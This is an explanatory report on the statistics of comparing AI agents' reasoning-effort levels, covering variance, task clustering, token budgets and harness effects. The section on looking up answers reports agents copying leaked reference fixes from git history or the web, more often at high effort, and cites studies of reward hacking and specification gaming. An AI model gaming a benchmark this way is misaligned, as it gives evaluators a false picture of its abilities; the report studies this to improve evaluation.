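In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested such predictions on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a school-mathematics benchmark that creates many versions of each problem from a template. Across samples of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the 10-template samples contained the true score only 51% of the time.

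The effect is much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical agent, differences between projects account for 3.4% of the variance in results. Even so, scores on 40 tasks from just two projects had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks picked at random. A small subset should therefore include tasks from many projects.

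Qiu measured scores for single agents, so we don't know how strongly paired differences between effort levels cluster. They probably cluster less than single-agent scores, since the typical share fell to 1.2% after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, and pairing also removes much of the effect of difficulty.

A sample with only a few groups of tasks is too small to estimate how much groups differ. The bootstrap, a common method, redraws the tasks at random many times, allowing repeats, and measures how much the result varies. The clustered version redraws whole groups instead. In Qiu's tests, where the groups were projects, the clustered bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time for subsets with two projects, and never for subsets with one. Using other agents' earlier results on the full benchmark worked better, because those results include information about how projects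 differ.

### How many passes it takes

The nine passes per agent that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for a 2-point gain come from a general formula. If σ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass and Δ is the true difference between two agents, then

passes per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

The formula multiplies by 2 because both scores vary. At the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)², or about 8.8, which rounds up to nine passes for each score. A 1-point difference takes 36. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the total for both scores is 9,000 runs for a 2-point difference and 36,000 for a 1-point difference. These numbers depend heavily on σ. Detecting a 1-point difference would take eight passes at the study's lowest σ, 0.7 points, and 51 at its highest, 1.8 points.

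This calculation holds the task set fixed. The σ comes from repeated passes over the same 500 tasks, so it includes w but not V. Nine passes is therefore a sensible minimum for claiming a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but not for claiming that the gain would carry over to other software problems. With V = 0.02, as in the table above, detecting a 2-point gain on tasks of this kind in general would take about 40 passes. Detecting a 1-point gain would take at least 1,570 tasks, because with 500 tasks V/n alone makes the smallest detectable difference 1.8 points, however many passes are run.

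A newer table, from Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), gives larger numbers, but they count runs of methods for improving agents automatically. In these methods, a language model proposes changes to an agent's prompts, notes or harness, and the system usually keeps the versions that score better. *The Resolution Hypothesis*, the paper containing the table, collected 171 results from nine papers. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, with the middle half of the leads between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance. The table shows how many runs of each method are needed to detect leads of those sizes with 80% power.

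| Benchmark | 1.2-point lead | 3.4-point lead | 6.6-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Here a run means improving an agent from scratch, then testing it once on every test task. Two runs differ partly because they produce different agents and partly because any agent's score varies each time it is tested. Scoring each finished agent many times removes most of the second kind of variation. That would cut the number of runs needed on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three, so most of the variation there comes from scoring.

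Comparing effort levels doesn't create a new agent each time, so only the scoring noise applies. For the three models that Zeng and colleagues ran on Terminal-Bench, this noise had a median standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.0 points over 53 test tasks. By the formula above, detecting a 3.4-point difference between two effort levels would take 17 to 22 passes over those tasks at each level. With all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, it would take perhaps 10 to 13 passes, if the other 36 tasks are about as noisy. These figures also assume a fixed set of tasks.

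### Is it the runs or the tasks?

Whether a tester should add runs or tasks depends on how V compares with 2w/K. Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each answered about 1,000 times by every model, the standard error from the choice of problems was usually less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint (a copy saved during training). Both ratios are for one answer per question. Squaring them gives the ratio of the variances, so 2w was usually more than four times V on MATH500 and about 36 times V for the two versions on SWE-bench Verified.

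Repeated runs are very useful when results are this noisy. On the SWE-bench tasks, the two versions were indistinguishable in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. When Wang also averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints of each version, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

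The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks 26 agents, each with at least five runs on each of 89 tasks. A bootstrap analysis that resampled whole tasks found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were indistinguishable from noise. The analysis attributed this to a shortage of tasks rather than to inconsistent agents. Differences between tasks accounted for 50 to 80% of the variation in an agent's results, and differences between repeated runs of the same task accounted for the rest.

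Both findings can be right, because the leaderboard has already averaged away much of the noise Wang found dominant. If 2w is four times V, as on MATH500, the choice of tasks accounts for a fifth of SE² with one run per task. With five runs, 2w/K shrinks to 0.8V and the choice of tasks accounts for 56%.

The two analyses also measure different things. The 50 to 80% figure describes the results of a single agent, which vary between tasks mainly because some tasks are harder than others. A paired comparison removes most of this variation. In the illustrative benchmark above, 60% of the variance in an agent's results is between tasks, yet V is only a tenth of 2w.

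The gaps on the leaderboard are also small, with ranks 5 to 13 spanning only 5 points, or about 0.6 points per rank. With the illustrative values of w and V, two agents with five runs on each of 89 tasks would have to differ by 5.1 points for the difference to be significant, which is about the whole distance from rank 5 to rank 13. Unlimited runs would only lower that threshold to 2.9 points. Even without run-to-run noise, reliably detecting a 0.6-point gap would take about 4,000 tasks. More runs of the same tasks won't reliably separate neighboring ranks here, but a tester who has run each task only once should usually start by running each one again.

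V could be small in a comparison of effort levels because both use the same model weights, much as Wang's two versions came from the same checkpoint. But V would be large if extra effort helped a lot on difficult tasks and not at all on easy ones. A pilot with several runs of each task at two effort levels would give an estimate of V for the model being tested.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. If it did make runs agree, each task would always succeed or always fail, and the variation would move from within tasks to between them, where reruns can't reduce it. In an example of Miller's, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0 every answer becomes fixed, and this variance triples to 1/4. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test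 of reasoning about code. Randomness in the answers caused more of the noise at temperature 0.8, and the choice of questions caused more at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

For tables that report only one pass per model, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two similar models is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 65%, that is about 2.1 percentage points for 500 tasks and 5.1 for 89.

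### Small benchmarks

The factor of 1.96 is based on the assumption that the average result follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. This approximation, justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), is good for thousands of tasks, but many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true pass rates. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

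The approximation fails when an agent passes every task. If it solves all 20, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the agent is certain to solve the next task. Wilson's interval for proportions gives 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every pass rate as equally likely also has a lower bound of 84%. Each takes one line of code. However, both apply to one run per task, and pooling repeated runs would again treat those runs as independent.

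Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In simulations of paired results on small benchmarks, the standard interval and the bootstrap both contained the true difference too rarely, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' answers. Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors only matter for very small probabilities. That seems right for a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench, at least when the pass rate isn't close to 0 or 100%. An interval that contains the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95% is a minor problem compared with the drop to 51% when Qiu ignored shared templates. The choice of formula matters more with 20 or 30 tasks.

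*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test for comparing two effort levels with one run of each task per level. The test ignores tasks that passed at both levels or failed at both, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, which left 13 for the test. Thirteen fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 58% of the time. The split would have had to be at least 11 to 2 to be statistically significant.

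### Five levels make ten pairs

An effort sweep with five levels allows ten different comparisons. If effort has no effect and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false positive in each comparison, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29% for five equally precise scores. It would be 40% if the comparisons were independent, but each level appears in four of them. A sweep of three models on four benchmarks involves 120 comparisons, and if effort had no effect, an average of six would look significant by chance.

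The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, each is tested at the 0.5% level, and keeping 80% power takes about 70% more runs. Comparing only neighbouring levels leaves four pairs and takes about 42% more runs. The tester has to choose those pairs before seeing the results, because picking the most promising pair afterwards raises the chance of a false positive again.

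The Terminal-Bench analysis compared all 325 pairs of agents and used a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant differences, here to 5%. It suits a broad search where a few mistakes are tolerable. The Bonferroni correction is safer for a company changing its default effort level based on one comparison.

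Picking the level with the highest score also tends to overstate that level's pass rate, even without a formal test. If five levels have the same true pass rate and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. New runs at the chosen level give a fairer estimate.

### When the difference isn't significant

A result that isn't significant often means only that the experiment was too small. If more effort truly raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2 points, a test with one pass at each effort level would detect the gain about 16% of the time, because the difference between two single passes typically has a standard error of about 2.1 points. In the other 84% of cases, a careless researcher would report that more effort made no difference.

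Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the gains they detect. In this example, a measured gain must be at least 4.2 points to be significant, more than twice the true gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites 2020 work by Card and colleagues, who found this kind of exaggeration in language research. If testers publish only significant results, the published gains from higher effort will be too large, even if every calculation is correct.

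An interval is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". In the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison, the pass rate fell by 3.4 points from high to xhigh effort, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.0 points (Wang's rule of thumb gives 3.7). The 95% interval runs from a loss of 11.3 points to a gain of 4.5, so the data are compatible with a serious drop, no effect or a useful improvement.

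To show that two levels are equivalent for practical purposes, a tester has to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit within that margin. The Terminal-Bench analysis described 23% of its 325 pairs of agents as statistically equivalent, but it had only failed to detect a difference between them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, met the same limit with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 questions. It ran OpenAI's gpt-oss at high effort with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Testers usually run such benchmarks 8 to 32 times and average the scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With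 the same assumptions, 32 answers would reduce it only to 6.9, and unlimited answers to 6.6.

With enough runs on a fixed set of tasks, almost any difference will be statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of being right on each question and the other with 61%. If each model answers every question once, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, so a 1-point difference can't be detected. With thousands of answers to each question, the same 1-point difference would be highly significant.

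## What else changes when effort changes

A comparison with enough tasks and runs can show clearly that an agent scores higher at xhigh effort than at low, but not why. The agent may be reasoning better or finding the answers on the internet more often. If it scores lower, it may be doing worse work or running out of time. More runs can't separate these explanations, because they repeat the same flawed experiment.

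### Limits that stop high effort first

Every benchmark limits its agents somehow, usually in time, tokens, calls to the model or money, and higher effort tends to use more of all four. Aggarwal and colleagues looked at five desktop-computer tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed at low, medium and high effort. On average, the model took 1,291 seconds and wrote about 30,000 tokens per task at low effort, compared with 3,024 seconds and about 74,000 tokens at high effort. Under a 45-minute limit (2,700 seconds), a typical low-effort run would finish but a typical high-effort run would count as a failure, although the model can do all five tasks at either level.

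Which limit matters depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents took more turns at higher effort on SWE-bench Verified. On τ²-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the number of turns barely changed, but agents wrote more tokens in each turn. A cap on turns would therefore restrict high-effort agents on SWE-bench Verified but not on τ²-bench.

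Longer reasoning also fills a model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) sooner. In *Argo-Bench*, 65 runs filled the window, all of them from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. Its score fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. The window limit may explain part of the drop, though a drop that small could also be chance.

Many harnesses postpone this problem with compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary and can lose details. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train other language models, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max used nearly twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium and compacted its history more often. It scored 17.2 at high and 19.7 at medium, a difference smaller than the medium score's margin of ±8.3. The newer GPT-5.3 Codex scored higher at high effort (17.8) than at medium (13.8), but used 2.8 times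 as many tokens.

A scoring rule can also act as a spending limit. Sun and colleagues followed the rules of SWE-Bench Pro, which count a run that costs more than $5 as a failure even if it passes all the tests. This suits a customer who would never pay more than $5, but it understates what an expensive effort level can do.

### Scores at every budget

The most thorough work on such limits comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, argues that evaluators should report a curve instead of a single score. They give each run a very large token budget and record when it succeeds. The score at a smaller budget t is then

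score(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, provided the agents don't pace themselves to the budget they have.

AISI found that about 8% of its short cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, those that take skilled people longer also needed more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

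In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and measured how much scores rose when budgets exceeded those typically used in published tests.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, at most (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
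| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Performance on the two software benchmarks improved little because their usual token budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI's briefing. Performance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, barely improved with a budget 600 times as large.

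To judge whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the curve is still rising at its end. If B is the largest budget, the slope in points per tenfold increase is

g = (score(B) − score(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A score that rises from 69% to 70% over the last doubling of the token budget gives a slope, g, of 3.3. In the study, growth counts as weak when g is below 1, and on Terminal-Bench all six models were still above that at 10 million tokens. But the threshold is easy to cross, because with 86 tasks and five runs of each, two additional successes in the second half of the budget are enough.

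These experiments varied the budget and kept effort fixed, at high for OpenAI's models and xhigh for Anthropic's, so they don't show how the curves for different effort levels compare. Low effort could plausibly lead at small budgets, because it finishes sooner, and fall behind at large ones. A test at a single budget would then favour whichever level was ahead there. An effort sweep should therefore include one curve per level.

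### Safety tests at one budget

Many safety tests are meant to establish that a model can't do something dangerous, but a model that fails with 2.5 million tokens may succeed with more. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the upward trend in the estimate is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

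AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase could cross a threshold that triggers stricter safeguards. An attacker could easily afford the higher token limit, since runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

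Raising the effort level without raising the budget could make a safety test less informative. If an agent at max effort uses up a small token budget before it finishes, the model will look weaker than it does at low effort, and the evaluator may mistake that result for the best the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, so their curves may not show the full effect of high effort.

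Raising the budget eventually becomes poor value. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain required twice as much extra budget as the one before. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a business, but a safety evaluator who stopped there would miss the successes that need a larger budget.

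### Looking up the answer

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects whose developers have already fixed the bugs. In the benchmark's original version, each project comes with its git history, which can include the developers' fix (the reference fix), and an agent that finds it can copy it.

On a sample of 44 tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix much more often at higher effort, rising from 15.9% of the time at low to 75.0% at xhigh. They then built a corrected environment that removed the history and blocked the internet except for approved sources of software packages. Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Sol solved eight tasks only in the original environment and none only in the corrected one, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

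At low effort, the solve rate fell only slightly, from 61.4% in the original environment to 59.1% in the corrected one. Xhigh effort seemed to add 15.9 points in the original environment but added nothing in the corrected one. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning level with the highest level tested.

| Model | Levels | Gain, original environment | Gain, corrected environment |
|---|---|---|---|
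| GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | 45.5 points | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | 15.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | high to max | 4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | low to max | 47.7 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | low to max | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | 25.0 | 18.2 |

With one run of each of 44 tasks, each model's gain is very uncertain, and the test could easily miss a true gain of 10 points for Sol. But the gain shrank for all eight models, and the average gain fell from 25.9 points to 8.2. The corrected scores may slightly understate performance at high effort, because Sol still tried to look up answers online in 68.2% of its xhigh runs and may have wasted steps on blocked searches.

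Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger test that found a smaller effect. The paper comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar block lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at max. The gain from low to max fell from 11.7 points to 7.7, so leaked answers accounted for about a third of the original gain. For GPT-5.5, the gain from medium to xhigh fell from 2.5 points to 0.2.

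Removing a project's history doesn't stop an agent from finding the fix if it can search the web. Jain had an AI agent audit 731 runs of Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro. It found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Of all the runs, 57% found it on the public web and 9% in the project's history.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended. All the models did so more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and each model had at least one environment where more effort reduced the exploits. Since more effort doesn't always mean more cheating, a tester who wants to know whether leaks affect a particular comparison has to read the runs or seal the environment.

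OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and sealing the benchmark doesn't fix them. If a task's tests require something its description omits, an agent that copies the reference fix will pass, but one that works from the description will probably fail at any effort level.

### Tasks that leave no room for a gain

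*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents revive old software that no longer runs or build working programs from a specification. Claude Opus 5 was tested at all five effort levels on two of the building tasks, a business-management system and a technical drawing program, but these turned out to be too easy to show any gain from higher effort.

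The business system passed all five of its checks at every effort level, while the cost rose from $1.00 at low to $4.79 at max. Liu and colleagues chose the drawing program because it had passed 29 of 31 checks, which seemed to leave room for improvement, but it scored 29 at every level. The identical failures made them suspect the grader, and they found it was wrong about both missing checks. Once they fixed it, all five levels scored 31 of 31, at costs from $6.95 to $15.93. They don't conclude that effort makes no difference, because there was nothing left for it to improve.

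Most benchmarks mix easy tasks that pass at both effort levels with harder ones, which makes the average gain look smaller. If 60 of 100 tasks always pass at both levels and higher effort adds 10 points on the other 40, the benchmark will show a gain of 4 points. The 60 easy tasks add no noise, so for a claim about these exact tasks, the full benchmark is about as informative as the 40 harder tasks alone, which would cost less to run. Tasks that always fail at both levels lower the average gain in the same way.

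Dropping easy tasks by keeping only those an agent failed at low effort creates a false gain if the tester reuses the runs that determined the choice. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task at both effort levels. On the tasks it failed at low effort, its low-effort pass rate would be 0%, and at high effort it would pass about half of them. To avoid this, the tester needs to rerun the chosen tasks at low effort or choose them using other models' results. Terminal-Bench does the latter and drops a task once the latest models from every family solve it in five out of five runs. Version 4.0 removed two tasks for this reason.

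### Whether the agent can check its work

An agent that can test its work relies less on reasoning alone to get it right. Latitude, a vendor of software for AI agents, ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of six bug-fixing tasks at all five effort levels. The agent could run the tests at any time, and it fixed the bug in all 18 runs at every level. Raising effort from low to max increased the cost of a fix from $0.13 to $0.24.

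Latitude then took a single bug, removed the tests and had the agent attempt it 13 times at each level. The agent never succeeded at low or medium, but it succeeded once at high, 3 times at xhigh and 8 times at max. The upward trend is far too strong to be chance, although no two neighbouring levels differ significantly. The bug was in a small piece of code that should respond to an event only once but sometimes responded twice. In the failed runs, the agent diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewrote a second file that already worked as intended, which broke something the hidden tests checked. In the successful runs at max, it reread the original file and added a short guard.

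These results come from one bug, which Latitude chose because models had never performed differently on any other task in its collection. The prompt also told the agent to change as little as possible, and Latitude suspects that higher effort helped mainly by making the agent follow this instruction more closely. The perfect scores with tests, like those of Liu and colleagues, don't show whether higher effort would help on harder tasks.

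McFadyen and colleagues provide broader evidence that feedback changes how much extra computation helps, though their evidence doesn't cover extra effort. They let models submit an answer, keep working and submit again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the later submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. These figures all count a run as successful if any submission was correct, so the gains without feedback include correct answers that a user wouldn't know to pick.

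### Machines and servers

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an engineering article from early 2026, describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model and harness. The strictest setting stopped the agent's computer environment as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power recommended for the task, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, which is more than many of the differences people hope to measure between effort levels.

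Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agents were solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others do the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised the score by just 1.54 points.

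Anthropic didn't vary effort in this experiment. If both effort levels run on identical machines, any benefit from the machines that is equal at both levels cancels out in a paired comparison. The benefit may not be equal if the agent runs more tests or heavier programs at high effort and therefore hits the memory limit more often. A tester can check for this by running each effort level with two amounts of memory and seeing whether the gain from effort changes.

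Load on the provider's servers may also affect scores. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because responses are slower at busy times, but it hasn't measured the effect formally. Slow responses most hurt runs that are already close to a time limit, which will mostly be high-effort runs. If someone runs low effort on Sunday night and high effort on Monday afternoon, part of the difference may come from server load. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

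### What to hold fixed and what to report

A fair comparison keeps the model version, tasks, prompt, harness, tools, internet access, machines and grader the same at every effort level. It also alternates between levels, so that each runs during both busy and quiet hours. The tester should confirm that the effort setting has an effect. Liu and colleagues inspected the requests leaving their system and found that they differed across all five levels. In the same project, another model's provider accepted their limit on output length but silently ignored it.

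A fixed harness can still favour one effort level. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on desktop tasks in two harnesses. When the model received instructions directly through OpenAI's programming interface, moving from low to medium effort raised its score from 61.8% to 75.6%. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same change lowered its score from 75.6% to 67.6%. A result from one harness may not hold in another, so a general claim about effort needs results from at least two.

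The right limits for a test depend on what it is meant to measure. A company that gives its agents ten minutes per job should test them with a ten-minute limit. A test of how effort changes ability needs limits loose enough that few runs reach them at any effort level. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. In both cases, the report should give each limit and the share of runs at each effort level that reached it.

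Testers can check whether a time limit was long enough, without new runs, by rescoring finished runs as if the limit had been shorter. *AlphaDiana* (2026) did this for 36 combinations of model, agent system and benchmark. In 35 of them, some shorter limit kept at least 99% of the original accuracy, so the actual limit was probably long enough. If accuracy falls as soon as the limit is shortened, the tester should try a longer one.

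Testers need to decide in advance how to count crashed runs. Sun and colleagues counted Terminal-Bench runs without a verdict as failures, while Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of 215 runs that had ended in connection or quota errors. The choice can affect effort levels differently because longer runs are more likely to crash. If a connection has a 1% chance of failing every ten minutes, a 20-minute run fails about 2% of the time and a 50-minute run about 5%. Counting crashes as failures therefore penalizes high effort, where runs are longer, but excluding them may remove mostly difficult tasks. Reporting the number of crashes at each effort level, and the results under both rules, lets readers see whether the choice matters.

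Reported results should also include the benchmark version, because an update can make old and new scores incomparable. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how each update affects old results. A change in the first digit means that the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so testers must run everything again. A change in the second means that only the graders have changed, so testers need only regrade the saved runs. Old results remain valid after a change in the third.

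## What comparisons of effort levels have found

Most published comparisons of effort levels are too small to detect a gain of a few points, but several are large enough to detect a big one. In one of the broadest, Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 competition-mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), need only a single answer to each question. At every effort level, the models attempted each mathematics problem ten times and each science question four times. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a 44-task sample of SWE-Bench Pro, need an agent, and the researchers could afford only one run per task at each level. Because max effort was so expensive, they tested the four commercial models only up to xhigh.

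### Eight models on two agent benchmarks

The table compares each model's Terminal-Bench pass rates at its lowest reasoning level and at the highest level tested, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Levels | Lowest level | Highest level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | 49.4% [39, 60] | 70.8% [61, 79] | +21.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | 65.2% [55, 74] | 74.2% [64, 82] | +9.0 |
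| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | 76.4% [67, 84] | 82.0% [73, 89] | +5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | 57.3% [47, 67] | 75.3% [65, 83] | +18.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | high to max | 71.9% [62, 80] | 71.9% [62, 80] | 0 |
| Inkling | low to max | 31.5% [23, 42] | 37.1% [28, 47] | +5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | low to max | 77.5% [68, 85] | 73.0% [63, 81] | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | 56.2% [46, 66] | 69.7% [59, 78] | +13.5 |

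Each interval describes a single score. In a paired comparison, Wang's rule of thumb gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about 5 points, so a change must reach about 10 points to be significant. Luna, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more than that. The other five changes could be due to chance, although a test of this size would usually miss a true gain of 5 points.

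The effect is clearer when the eight models are pooled. Together they solved 61 more tasks at the higher effort level, out of 712 attempts at each level, an average gain of 8.6 points. Judging by the run-to-run noise that Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench, chance would rarely move that average by more than 3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the intervals are nearly 30 points wide, the average gain was 8.2 points once the models could no longer access the leaked answers.

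On the single-answer benchmarks, the models that started lowest gained the most. On AIME, Kimi K3 rose from 65.7% at low effort to 90.7% at max effort, while Sol had little room to improve and rose from 96.7% to 99.7%. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling rose from 65.3% to 87.9% and Sol from 91.0% to 93.1%.

Six of the models can run either at low effort or with reasoning switched off, and three of them did better on Terminal-Bench with it off. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of the tasks without reasoning, 57.3% at low effort and 75.3% at xhigh. It also did worse at low effort than without reasoning on both single-answer benchmarks, possibly because Anthropic has separate controls for thinking and effort. The runs without reasoning switched thinking off but apparently left effort at its default, which is high. A tester who compared only low with xhigh would attribute the 18-point gain to reasoning, even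 though Sonnet 5 scored just as high without it.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. Running a model twice at the same level would also produce losses like these. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, the chance that it passes one run and fails the next is p(1 − p), and the average of this over all tasks is the w of the earlier formulas. The noise that Zeng and colleagues measured implies a w between 0.065 and 0.085 on Terminal-Bench. An agent that ran the 89 tasks twice at the same level would therefore lose six to eight tasks on the second run and gain about as many. Sol lost eight tasks and gained five between high and xhigh.

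Sun and colleagues checked their result with repeated runs, using published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview). Its developers had run each task four times at every effort level, and their tests included five of the eight models. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved at a level if any of the four runs passed, so a task was lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed.

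Every model still lost at least one task at every step between neighbouring levels. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, while Sol gained 2 and lost 3. But four runs per level don't remove chance either. A task with a 30% chance of success passes at least once in four runs 76% of the time. Even if an agent's ability doesn't change, there is an 18% chance that it will solve such a task at one level and fail all four runs at the next. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Sonnet 5's 7 to 12 would occur 36% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance". Their advice to users holds whatever the cause, because a user who pays for one high-effort run can't be sure it will succeed where a low-effort run would have.

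The DeepSWE runs are better evidence about average performance. Sun and colleagues calculated each model's pass@2 at both ends of its range.

| Model | Levels | Two attempts at the lower level | Two attempts at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low, xhigh | 2.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low, xhigh | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, xhigh | 59.6% | 79.9% |
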